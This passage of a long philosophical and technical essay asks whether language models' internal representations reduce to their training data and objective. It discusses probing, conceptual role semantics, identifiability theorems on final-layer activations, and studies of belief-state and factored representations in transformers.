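They support the second premise with work such as Hewitt and Manning's structural probe and studies in which word vectors matched human judgments about concepts. Intervention studies have since provided better evidence for some grammatical features. The argument is weakest in the step to its conclusion, which needs the further premise that whatever training does not explicitly reward cannot reduce to training.

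That premise is false in general. Suppose we fit a straight line to the prices of flats, price = a + b × area, by minimising the squared errors. The slope b is the price per additional square metre. It emerges without being mentioned in the objective, yet the data and the objective determine it completely as long as the flats differ in size.

Language offers a closer example. Word2vec, a small network from 2013, learns one vector per word by predicting missing words from their context. Nobody trains it on semantic relations, but it produces the regularities that Grindrod describes. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014, as Grindrod reports, that one version of it implicitly factorises a table of how strongly words and contexts are associated. The table holds the pointwise mutual information of each word w and context word c:

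PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ]

If "queen" and "throne" occur together eight times as often as chance predicts, their pointwise mutual information is ln 8, or 2.08. If they occur together only as often as chance predicts, it is zero. The inner product of the two vectors Word2vec learns approximates this value, apart from a constant. These semantic relations therefore emerge without explicit training, yet they can be computed from counts of word pairs. A transformer does much more than Word2vec, and its representations may not reduce to such counts, but their emergence without explicit training isn't enough to show this.

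The inference also fails for the other senses of "reducible". A model doesn't copy its parse trees from the corpus, but that is because ordinary text contains no parse trees. Emergence doesn't show that data and objective leave the representation undetermined, since they determined it completely in the case of the flats. They don't completely determine the vectors of Word2vec or of a transformer without layers, but this freedom comes from the mathematics of factorisation, whether or not anyone trained the model on semantic relations.

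The last sense is whether citing the data and objective fully explains a representation, and here the third premise partly counts against the conclusion. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that if telling the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge helps a model predict the next token, training will teach it to draw that distinction. As with verb agreement, this explains why the model draws the distinction but not how it does so.

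Van Dijk and colleagues come close to granting this, since they give the linguistic information "hidden" in web text as a reason why emergence should not be too surprising. If a model "(partially)" reconstructs that information, as they put it, the text is its source. "Partially" most naturally means that the model recovers some of the information in the text. For the representation to be irreducible, part of it would have to come from somewhere other than the text, such as the architecture or the course of training, and they do not argue that it does.

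Their case is stronger against the narrower view that models can only reproduce statistical regularities and that nothing inside them deserves study. The second premise is enough to answer that view. Van Dijk and colleagues worry that such "underclaiming" discourages detailed research into how models work, a concern that does not depend on irreducibility.

### What Piantadosi and Hill argue

Van Dijk and colleagues support their conclusion by citing work that is mainly about meaning. Millière and Buckner explain that Piantadosi and Hill rely on conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept gets its meaning from its place in a network of inferences and other connections. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, although neither has a clear referent in the world. People use their concepts when they write, so text is rich evidence of how those concepts are connected, and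 a model can learn the connections from it.

This only partly supports van Dijk and colleagues. If meaning depends on roles, we do have to examine how a model's states relate to one another to find out what those states mean. But Piantadosi and Hill think models can learn these roles because the text reveals them, which gives us little reason to deny that the roles come from the data.

A focus on relations also makes the freedom to change coordinates less important. If the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" equals the difference between those for "man" and "woman", the two differences stay equal after we multiply all four vectors by the same matrix. Two models that differ only by such a change would have different activations, but their vectors would play the same roles. On this theory, data and objective could largely determine what the vectors mean without determining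 the vectors themselves.

Millière and Buckner list several objections to the theory. If every connection contributes to meaning, any change in the connections could change the meaning of every word. Two training runs that connect "whale" with slightly different words would then give all their other words different meanings too. It is also hard to derive the conditions under which a sentence is true from the connections between words. And next-token statistics may only resemble inferential roles. Piantadosi and Hill draw on the philosopher Ned Block's version of the theory, which required roles to mediate between sensory input and behaviour. Language models have neither in any straightforward sense.

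These objections apply less to grammar than to most concepts. An internal state can represent "the subject is plural" without any contact with the world beyond text. Its role is to respond to plural subjects and make verbs like "are" more likely, and interventions can test whether it does.

### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that, because pretraining minimises next-token prediction error, a model does nothing but predict tokens and therefore cannot have sophisticated capabilities such as reasoning. They say that people who argue this way overlook later training, which optimises models for other things, and wrongly treat the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does.

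An earlier version, from 2024, also covered people who dismiss a model as a collection of statistical or matrix calculations. Klein (2025) quotes that version in *What Do Language Models Model?* and adds two replies. He says that such people should go further, since a computer at bottom contains only logic gates, and that one could also dismiss a human brain as sloshing chemicals.

Van Dijk and colleagues leave the later training stages aside, so the point about those stages does not help their argument. For them, it matters more that people confuse the training objective with a description of the model. Lin makes a related distinction between a model and the product built around it. A company can connect a model to search engines and other tools, and feed their results back into the next prompt. Each call to the model is still next-token prediction, but that phrase poorly describes what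 the whole system does.

The conclusion of a fallacious argument may still be true for other reasons. Not every argument from a model's design is fallacious. Millière and Buckner, for example, cite results in complexity theory that prove limits on what a transformer can compute. Shanahan does not clearly commit the fallacy in its full form, because in the passages that Grzankowski and colleagues quote, he treats prediction as *sufficient* for reasoning tasks rather than incompatible with them.

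### Functions and genes

Grzankowski and colleagues want a positive reason to say that models are more than next-token predictors. They first ask why a reductionist should stop at tokens rather than go further and say that a model only manipulates numbers. The natural answer is that its designers optimised it to predict tokens, so predicting tokens is its function. They argue that if we accept this answer, we should also accept that a system gains a new function when people optimise it for a new purpose.

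They illustrate this with two products. Play-Doh started out as wallpaper cleaner. When children began to play with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but they say there is little evidence that the company has reformulated it for that use, so it remains a water displacer. Chat models are like Play-Doh because developers fine-tune them to answer questions and give advice.

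By the same standard, a model that has only been pretrained is like WD-40, because people may use it to answer questions but nobody has adjusted it for that. The argument therefore does not apply to van Dijk and colleagues' claim, and most of the evidence about grammar also comes from models trained on prediction alone. Grindrod raises a further doubt in a related debate about whether fine-tuning can make a model's states be about the world. He argues that it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure made the difference, when GPT-3 beat earlier fine-tuned models on many tasks without being fine-tuned itself. This point is now somewhat weaker, since Millière and Buckner report that models with an extra training stage for reasoning consistently do better on reasoning tasks. But it still holds for subject-verb agreement, which models learn in pretraining.

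The argument works better if we apply it to parts of a model. An organ can have a function that the whole animal does not, such as the heart's function of pumping blood. Millière and Buckner suggest that next-token prediction puts strong pressure on a model's internal states to track the syntactic roles of words. If a state survives training because it tracks whether the subject is singular or plural, that is plausibly its function, even in a base model whose overall function is prediction.

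Grzankowski and colleagues' other argument is an analogy with evolutionary biology. On the "gene's-eye view", which Richard Dawkins popularised, natural selection acts only on genes. Critics reply that some genetic elements spread copies of themselves even though they disrupt the genome that carries them, and that understanding this conflict requires recognising selection at both levels. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, the units that get copied, from interactors, the units whose interactions with the world determine which replicators succeed. Grzankowski and colleagues compare tokens to replicators, and sentences and paragraphs to interactors. Someone who considers only token prediction can see how a model assembles a paragraph, but misses the organisation that makes the paragraph a sensible answer.

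They support the comparison with a formal link between evolution and reinforcement learning. In a simple learning model, each possible response i has a weight wᵢ, and the learner picks it with probability

pᵢ = wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ

A successful response gains weight. If two responses each have weight 1, a reward of 1 raises the successful one's weight to 2 and its probability from 1/2 to 2/3. A type of organism that reproduces more than its rivals increases its share of a population in much the same way.

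In pretraining, however, the loss depends directly on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The model does not pick a token at random and wait for a reward. The formal link therefore fits later reinforcement learning better than it fits pretraining, when models learn grammar. Pretraining also lacks the conflict between levels that makes the biological case persuasive. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so predicting texts better means predicting tokens better.

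So the comparison with genes is weak, but the point about explanation does not depend on it. When a model writes "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", we can learn something from finding that its internal state encoded a singular subject. The phrase "only a next-token predictor" is false if it rules out that explanation, and if it doesn't, it is true of a base model but tells us little about what is inside it.

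### What makes a state a representation

Machine-learning researchers use "representation" for almost anything between input and output. *Representation in large language models* argues that this makes the word nearly meaningless, and offers four conditions that are together sufficient for a system to represent a feature. An internal state must carry information about the feature and play a causal role in the mechanism behind the system's behaviour, two conditions that resemble those Millière and Buckner set. The system must also be able to use the information, and that use must enable behaviour that is robust to small changes in circumstances.

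Goldstein and Levinstein take a broader approach in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, collecting five conditions from rival theories and arguing that language models meet all of them. Internal states should carry information, have effects, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. The structural condition is of little use for grammatical number, which is a single contrast. It suits parse trees better, since structural probes find distances between words that resemble distances in a tree. But Millière and Buckner point out that structural resemblances are easy to find, and that one counts only if the system exploits it, which structural probes alone do not establish.

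Selection matters most to whether a model's representations reduce to its training data or objective. On teleosemantic theories, a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and it gets this function from its history of selection. A frog that snaps at a speck of dirt has made a mistake because its visual system evolved to catch flies. For a language model, the relevant history is its training.

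Suppose that a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained model. The two models would behave identically, and every probe and intervention would give the same results. Under the four conditions in *Representation in large language models*, both would represent the subject's number. On a strict teleosemantic theory, only the trained model does, because only its states have a history of selection. The training data and objective then help to make the state a representation. Under the four conditions, they explain how the state arose, but what it represents depends on how the model works now. Whether a model's representations reduce to its training therefore depends partly on which theory of representation is correct, and measuring activations can't settle that.

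### Statistics, structure and the corpus

Klein accepts that models represent facts about language but doubts that they process it as people do. People seem to need branching structures such as trees. In a transformer that processes text from left to right, later words leave the activations at earlier positions essentially unchanged. The vector at "fish" is therefore the same in "To fish, you need a rod" and "To fish, you are a giant", even though "fish" is a verb in the first and a noun in the second. Klein concludes that such models can probably keep only a linear order, and that they model the corpus rather than the human capacity that produced it.

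Klein's positive claim is that a transformer imitates an automaton, a device that moves from one state to another as it reads each word. A toy automaton for subject-verb agreement could store whether the first noun is singular or plural, then lock that state when it reaches a preposition. On "The keys to the cabinet", it would enter the state "plural" at "keys", lock it at "to", and remain in it at "cabinet". A transformer could reach the same result without going word by word if an attention head at each position attended directly to the first noun. Liu and colleagues, whose work Klein draws on, showed in 2022 that such shortcuts should exist for a great many automata.

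Klein calls the account speculative, and he released the paper as a draft he was not entirely happy with. He grants that a later position could store the structure of everything before it, but sees no obvious way for a transformer to do this. However, the position at "giant" can attend to "fish" and record that it was a noun, even though the vector at "fish" no longer changes. Arora and colleagues traced information about a negation along this kind of path, from the subject through several later words. They traced a single feature rather than a whole tree, so Klein's doubt about trees remains open. His account also gives little support for reducing models to their data. He notes that indefinitely many automata can handle the same finite set of strings, so the corpus does not determine which one a model imitates.

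Another sceptical reply accepts that capabilities emerge but denies that this is mysterious. Millière and Buckner attribute to Anna Rogers the point that we can often trace a capability back to the training data afterwards. A model that produces plausible chess moves is less surprising once we learn that it was trained on thousands of recorded games. Because surprise depends on how well we know the corpus, it is fair to object when surprise is treated as evidence of irreducibility. But finding the games explains why the model could learn chess, and leaves open whether it tracks the board, follows local rules of thumb, or recalls sequences of moves. A web-sized corpus also contains some precedent for almost anything, so a match found afterwards is weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand.

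In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2025) respond to the charge that models rely on shallow statistical tricks. They agree that a string's probability is a poor guide to whether it is grammatical. GPT-2, a 2019 model, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹. It gives the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, which is 64 times lower, because the words are rarer. Controlled comparisons avoid this problem by changing only the verb. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are", GPT-2 always preferred the correct verb when the subject was plural, and did so 79% of the time when it was singular. People reach about 85% on this task. Futrell and Mahowald concede that simple counts of short word sequences also do fairly well on parts of the BLiMP benchmark, so not every success is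 evidence that a model has learned grammar.

Their deeper reply is that statistics and structure are compatible. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a "real pattern", an abstraction that counts as real because it makes prediction simpler. The decimal expansion of 3227/555 is 5.8144144144…, and anyone who notices the repeating 144 can give the millionth decimal digit without calculating the ones before it. The category "grammatical subject" similarly makes English verbs easier to predict. Learning this pattern would help a model predict new sentences, even if the circuits that implement it are messy and match the linguist's category only roughly.

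This answers the charge of *mere* statistics, but it does not make grammar irreducible to the text. The repeating 144 is a pattern in the digits, and if grammar compresses English, it is likewise a pattern in the English. A pattern in behaviour also does not guarantee that a single internal state corresponds to it.

Futrell and Mahowald's discussion of learning provides a better argument for irreducibility. Suppose a learner has read "Is the man happy?" and "The man who is tall is happy", but no question with a clause inside its subject. It could form questions by moving the main verb to the front, which gives "Is the man who is tall happy?", or by moving the first "is", which gives "Is the man who tall is happy?". Both rules fit everything it has read, so neither the text nor an objective that only scores predictions of that text can determine which one it adopts. Something else must. For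 neural networks, Futrell and Mahowald suspect a mild bias towards simple solutions, which probably comes from the way training adjusts the weights.

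## Mathematical results on what data and objective determine

The learner in Futrell and Mahowald's example can choose between two rules because it has read too little. A single question such as "Is the man who is tall happy?" would show which rule is right. Identifiability theory is the branch of statistics that studies when observations determine a model's internal quantities. It gives an exact answer for how much the last layer could still vary in a model that had read unlimited text and predicted it perfectly.

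### Models with identical predictions

Let f(x) be the activation vector that a transformer computes from a context x at the end of its last layer, and let g(y) be the learned output vector for token y. The model turns these into probabilities as follows:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

The sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. It is the same for all tokens, so it cancels when we compare a token y with some fixed reference token y₀:

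log [ p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x) ] = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

Now take a second model, with vectors f′ and g′ of the same length, that gives every token the same probability as the first model in every context. The left side of this equation is then the same for both models, so the right side must be too. Choose as many tokens as the vectors have entries, and write their differences g(y) − g(y₀) as the columns of a matrix L for the first model and L′ for the second. Then

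Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x), and therefore f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ f′(x) = A f′(x)

The matrix A is the same for every context, so one invertible linear map converts all of one model's final activations into the other's. Roeder and colleagues published this theorem in 2021, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from it.

The last step requires L to have an inverse. To ensure this, the theorem makes its main assumption, the diversity condition, which says that the final activations and the differences between output vectors must each vary in every direction of the space. Suppose the space has three dimensions, but all the differences between output vectors lie in a plane. The part of f(x) perpendicular to that plane then has no effect on any probability, so two models can differ arbitrarily in that part and still make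 identical predictions. Real models probably meet the condition. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 output vectors in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions.

So the final activations of a full transformer, like those of a transformer without layers, are determined up to multiplication by an invertible matrix A. If a linear probe can read "the subject is plural" from one model's final activations, another linear probe can read it equally well from the other's, whatever their architectures. Lengths and angles are not determined, because A may stretch some directions more than others.

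### Models with nearly identical predictions

Two separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities, so we need to know what happens when their predictions are only close. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra penalty for predicting with one set of probabilities when another is correct. For the model that gave "are" a probability of 0.6 when the true frequency was 0.9, the average penalty is 0.58, compared with 0.33 for predicting with the true frequencies, so the divergence is about 0.25. The next-token objective pushes this quantity towards zero.

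Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small KL divergence guarantees nothing about the representations. Two models can be as close as we like by this measure while no linear map relates their final activations. Their proof swaps output vectors between tokens and moves the activations along with them. A small version with four verbs in a plane illustrates the idea:

| Direction of the output vector | First model | Second model |
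|---|---|---|
| East | is | is |
| North | are | are |
| West | were | was |
| South | was | were |

Suppose one of these verbs is correct in each context, and the context's activation is a unit vector in the direction of that verb's output vector. All output vectors have length ρ. The activation's inner product with the output vectors is then ρ for the correct verb, 0 for its two neighbours and −ρ for the verb opposite. With ρ = 3, both models give the correct verb a probability of 0.91, and the KL divergence between them is 0.13. Raising ρ to 12 leaves the activations unchanged, but the probability rises to 0.99999 and the divergence falls to 0.00007.

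In the first model, the plural contexts lie north and west and the singular ones east and south, so a straight line separates them and a linear probe can read grammatical number without error. In the second model, the plural contexts lie north and south and the singular ones east and west. No straight line separates them, so any linear probe misclassifies at least one of the four. A linear map cannot turn one arrangement into the other, because linear maps keep opposite vectors opposite, and "is" and "were" are opposite only in the first model.

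The two models' predictions differ only for verbs to which both assign almost no probability. In a context that requires "is", the first model assigns "was" a higher probability than "were", and the second does the reverse. At ρ = 12, the more likely of these wrong verbs has a probability of about six in a million.

Nielsen and colleagues also simulated pairs of models built this way. As they lengthened the output vectors, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the activations, which is 1 when a linear map relates them, never rose above 0.001.

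Such pairs could exist in theory without training ever producing them. Nielsen and colleagues offer evidence that training does produce them. They trained image classifiers twice on the same photographs. In one network, the activations for trucks lay between those for cars and ships, and in the other between those for cars and horses. The losses on new images were nearly the same, 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation was only 0.55. The KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so their predictions were not close. The experiment therefore shows that models can do equally well with different representations, but not that training leads to the near-identical predictions of the theorem.

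*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, traces the problem to those near-zero probabilities. It instead measures closeness by the logits, the inner products f(x) · g(y) that the model converts into probabilities. Logit distance counts every token equally, however improbable. In the four-verb example with ρ = 12, the two models' logits are 17 apart in every context, although the KL divergence is almost zero. The follow-up proves that a small enough logit distance does make the final representations nearly linearly related.

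One might hope to rescue KL divergence by assuming that no token ever has a probability below some floor τ. The follow-up proves that the squared logit distance is then at most

(4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

With 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the factor in front is at least 23 million, which makes the guarantee too weak to be useful.

The difference between the two measures matters in practice when a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". In one test, the teacher classified pictures of birds and also encoded attributes such as crest colour in its final activations. Students trained to minimise KL divergence classified the birds well, but linear classifiers recovered the attributes from their activations with accuracy barely above the chance rate of 3%. For students trained to match the teacher's logits with one version of the loss, the linear classifiers' accuracy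 was 17 percentage points lower than for the teacher.

All these experiments used images or synthetic data. In text, several continuations are often plausible, and their probabilities constrain the representation more than a near-certain label does. But most of the 50,000 tokens are still very unlikely in any given context, so the same problem could arise. Nielsen and colleagues found in their 2025 synthetic tests that wider networks learned more similar representations, so the representations of large language models may be more similar than the theorem requires. Finding out would take a comparison of separately trained language models.

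### Earlier layers and models of different sizes

The theorems so far cover only the last layer, whereas most probing studies find syntax easiest to read in the middle ones. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extended the theory to earlier layers. If training determines a network's outputs, then the activations at an earlier layer are the same in every perfectly trained copy, up to a rotation, reflection or shift and an error of at most

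ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ

Here c and Δ are constants that do not depend on the model. The later layers can stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. If they preserve distances exactly, L is zero and so is the error. The square root is 0.46 if they can change distances by 10%, and 1.73 if they can double or halve them.

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is hard to test. It also looks hard for a language model to meet. If a middle layer stores something that will matter only several words later, the remaining layers have to turn different activations into the same next-token prediction. To do that, they must shrink the distance between those activations to almost nothing.

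Models also come in different sizes, and an invertible matrix cannot relate vectors of 1,000 entries to vectors of 4,000. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) removed the requirement of equal vector lengths, along with the diversity condition. They proved that if two models make identical predictions, an invertible linear map relates the parts of their final activations that affect the predictions. These parts have the same number of dimensions in both models, while the rest of the activations are unconstrained.

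They then asked which of the regularities that researchers find in one model must hold in every model with the same predictions. One example is that the difference between the output vectors for "easy" and "easiest" tends to be parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". For verbs, the corresponding claim is that the step from "is" to "are" is parallel to the step from "was" to "were". Within the part of the space that affects predictions, this is true exactly when some number β satisfies

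log [ p(are | x) / p(is | x) ] = β log [ p(were | x) / p(was | x) ]

in every context x. If β is 1, then wherever "are" is four times as probable as "is", "were" is four times as probable as "was". The equation mentions only probabilities, so anyone could check it without opening the model. This kind of parallelism is therefore a property of the predictions, and every model that makes those predictions has it.

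The same is true of some facts about whole sentences. Suppose we add the question "Is the text written in English?" to a context, and the final activation after the question is a linear function, plus a constant, of the final activation before it. A linear probe on the earlier activation can then predict the model's answer. Marconato and colleagues proved that if one model has this property, every model with the same predictions has it too, as long as we consider only the parts of the activations that affect predictions. The same would apply to the question "Is the subject plural?"

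Researchers have observed more regularity than these theorems guarantee. Published plots of whole activation vectors often show parallel lines, although two models with identical predictions could have very different values in the parts of those vectors that do not affect predictions. Large distortions in those parts would hide the lines. Marconato and colleagues suggest that real models may happen to meet the diversity condition, in which case no such parts exist, or that the architecture or training algorithm makes undistorted solutions more likely. Under the second explanation, the representation would depend on something besides data and objective.

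### Beliefs about a hidden state

The identifiability theorems compare models with one another but do not describe the representation that perfect prediction leads to. Other theoretical work starts from the process that produces the text and derives what an ideal predictor must track.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. The source has three hidden states, named for what it will emit next: S₀ for 0, S₁ for 1, and S_R for the random bit. Someone who starts reading in the middle does not know which state the source is in. The reader's belief state is a list of three probabilities, one for each hidden state, and it begins as (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

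Suppose the first token is 1. That rules out S₀. S₁ always emits 1 and S_R does so half the time, so S₁ is now twice as likely as S_R to have been the state. The source has since moved on, from S₁ to S_R or from S_R to S₀, which makes the new belief (1/3, 0, 2/3). If the next token is 0, there are two explanations. The source may have been in S₀, with probability 1/3, and moved to S₁. Or it may have been in S_R, with probability 2/3, emitted 0 by chance, and moved to S₀. Both routes have a probability of 1/3, so the belief after "10" is (1/2, 1/2, 0). In general, the update is

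η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

where η is the old belief, x is the new token, and the entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that state i emits x and moves to state j. The denominator adds up the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾ so that the new probabilities sum to one.

The starting belief and the belief after "10" give the same prediction for the next token. At the start, the probability of 0 is 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2), or 1/2. After "10" it is also 1/2, since the source is equally likely to be in S₀ or S₁. But the two beliefs give different probabilities for the next two tokens. The string "00" can occur only when the random bit comes first and is 0. At the start, the probability of this is 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6. After "10" it is zero, because the source cannot be in S_R. A network that stored only its prediction for the next token could not distinguish the two beliefs.

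### Whether transformers represent these beliefs

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on text from sources with known hidden states, then fitted a linear map from the activations to an ideal reader's beliefs about those states. The first source had three hidden states, and its possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. The same fractal appeared in a plane within the 64-dimensional residual stream. It emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression produced only a blob at the centre. For this source, however, the next-token predictions preserve the arrangement of the beliefs, so the result doesn't show whether the network stored anything beyond those predictions.

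The second source was better suited to that question. It repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. An ideal reader can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the transformer's representations of these states matched distances between the beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. For distances between next-token predictions, R² was 0.31.

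This worked only when they joined the activations of all layers into one long vector, since no single layer contained the whole arrangement. The last layer can discard any distinction that does not affect the next token. Shai and colleagues appear to have computed the figure of 0.95 from the output of the linear map, which they had fitted to the belief states. The figure therefore shows that such a map fits well, but it is weaker evidence of how the original activations are arranged.

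Some map from activations to belief states must exist, because different inputs almost surely produce different activations, as *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves for the last token. The finding adds that a linear map is enough, which prediction does not require. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the task with the 36 belief states perfectly but does not represent the beliefs linearly. Data and objective therefore do not determine the form of the representation even in this small case, and training produces a form that linear probes can read.

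Shai and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so they could not tell whether the transformer uses the beliefs it represents. Their sources were also small, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. An exact belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model could store only a compressed version.

### Whether this goes beyond the objective

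The objective is a sum over all positions, so a distinction that does not improve the prediction at the current position can still improve the prediction at the next one. The fact that belief states contain more than the current next-token prediction therefore does not by itself support van Dijk and colleagues' claim that representations do not reduce to the objective.

Suppose a network that reads token by token treated the belief after "10" as if it were the starting belief. Its next prediction would still be correct. But if the next token is 0, the source must have been in S₀, and the token after that is certain to be 1. The network would give 1 a probability of only 2/3, because from the starting belief a 0 is followed by another 0 one time in three. Its loss on that token would be −ln(2/3), or about 0.41, while a network that kept the two beliefs apart would have a loss of 0. Keeping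 them apart therefore lowers the loss, even though each scored prediction covers only one token.

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give a general version of this argument. They proved that minimising next-token loss at a suitable size makes a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward, produce text that resembles the training text over longer stretches, in the sense that no checker below a given size can reliably tell the network's next k tokens from real ones. For instance, if a small checker could spot ungrammatical sentences, a network that produced too many of them could not have the lowest loss for its size, because correcting them would lower the loss.

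This theorem concerns a network's outputs, so it does not determine the network's internal states. It also does not imply that every pattern is learnable. Cao and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A writer can easily produce such texts by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a model continuing the text must factorise the product, which is believed to be infeasible for large enough numbers.

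The argument from later penalties is weaker for transformers than for recurrent networks, because a transformer can use attention to recompute a distinction from earlier tokens when a later prediction depends on it, while a recurrent network cannot recover a distinction it has discarded. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's implications are much less obvious for transformers, and they treat the presence of belief states in transformers as a hypothesis that their experiments support.

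Belief states also make the representation easier to derive from the data source. Anyone who knows the source can use the update rule to calculate the ideal beliefs and predict their arrangement before training a network, as Shai and colleagues did. Infinitely many sets of hidden states can generate the same text, but one can define an ideal reader's state by the probabilities it gives to all possible continuations. Those probabilities depend only on the distribution of the text, so the derivation doesn't require choosing the right hidden states.

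The belief states can be computed from the full distribution of sequences, but not from counts of token pairs, which are enough to determine some of the geometry of word vectors. In the source with two random bits and their comparison, any two tokens are uncorrelated, so pair counts contain no information about its structure.

### Beliefs in more natural text

Nobody can write down the hidden states of English, so it is hard to test whether language models track beliefs about them. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known hidden state to otherwise ordinary text. A language model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote 400,000 short passages while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions from a sparse autoencoder. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token the process kept the current direction with 95% probability and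 otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. A new transformer with 110 million weights then learned to predict this text without any information about the directions.

Jerpelea knew the rules and the writing model's probabilities, and so could calculate exactly what an ideal reader would believe about the current direction. A linear map recovered these beliefs from the new model's activations with an R² of 0.49. The map's most probable direction was correct 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal reader's.

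Most of this success did not depend on the ring. Jerpelea trained a second model on text in which the process could jump from any direction to any other, and that model's R² on the original passages was 0.41. It had presumably learned to recognise how each direction affects the text, which is enough once a direction has been active for a while. The first model's R² was 0.08 higher, probably because it had learned which directions follow which. The two models did equally well before the first change of direction in a passage, when knowing the ring does not help.

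The ring had a clearer effect on how the model arranged the eight directions. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each direction, using only tokens before the first change to exclude traces of earlier directions. At one layer, a circle through the eight averages in the ring's order accounted for 38% of the variation between them, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the control models, the ring's order did not stand out. The eight directions had no relation to one another before Jerpelea arranged them in a ring, so this part of the geometry must come from the statistics of the text. An ordinary plot of the averages showed no circle, so the circle was not the dominant pattern.

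Evidence from a model trained on real text is weaker. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of dictionary items whose joint activity forms a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Each corner would stand for certainty about one hidden state, and points in between for uncertainty. If the model encodes uncertainty this way, a point's position in the shape should predict the next token better than any single dictionary item does. Five of 13 candidate groups passed this test on at least one set of samples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

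One of the five seems to concern grammatical person, with corners for third-person, first-person and second-person text. It was the only one of the five for which pushing activations towards a corner changed the model's writing more reliably than in the random groups. But it passed the predictive test only near the corners, and single items predicted better in the interior, where a belief divided between two grammatical persons should be most useful. The language model that judged the text also could not reliably recognise the second-person corner. This group looks more like it represents grammatical person than uncertainty about it. Levinson describes the findings as preliminary.

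### A preference for separate parts

A sentence has several properties, such as the number of its subject and the tense of its verb. A model could represent a separate probability distribution for each property, or one joint distribution over all their combinations. Five properties with three possible values each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Because probabilities must sum to one, the joint distribution needs 242 dimensions, while the separate distributions need two each, or ten in total. If the properties stay independent given the text so far, multiplying the separate distributions gives the joint one, so both forms allow equally good predictions.

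In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which form transformers learn. They ran five small processes in parallel and combined their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432, so a token's label did not reveal its five parts. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, close to the prediction for separate beliefs. The beliefs about different processes lay in nearly perpendicular parts of the space. This was also true of a model with 480 dimensions, which had more than enough dimensions for the joint form.

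For the last layer, the identifiability results offer a simpler explanation of the low-dimensional form than a bias in the transformer that the objective does not explain. When the five processes are independent, the probability of a token is the product of the probabilities of its five parts, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. The log-ratios that determine f(x) can then vary in at most 12 dimensions, because three of the processes have three possible outputs and the other two have four (3 × 2 + 2 × 3). Any model with the right predictions must have this low-dimensional form in the part of its last layer that affects them. The experiment also could not test whether the model represents more than it needs to predict the next token, because each belief in these processes corresponds to exactly one set of next-token probabilities.

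This explanation does not cover the earlier layers, which could in principle have used the joint form. Yet the separate parts were already visible in the vectors the trained model assigned to tokens before the first layer.

A second experiment gives better evidence of a preference. Shai and colleagues gave each token a fixed probability of being replaced by a random one. A reader then cannot tell whether a token is informative about all five processes or none, so beliefs about the processes become linked, and keeping them separate loses some information. The transformers' representations still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps at every noise level tested. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they later expanded into further dimensions as training continued to improve the predictions.

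The architecture or the way training adjusts the weights must therefore explain why the network, for a time, had a representation that its data and objective did not favour. The expansion shows that the objective can override this tendency when it makes predictions sufficiently worse. Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs also came closer to the separate form than to the joint one, though less cleanly at larger sizes, so the tendency does not seem to depend on attention.

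## Tracing features and predictions back to the training text

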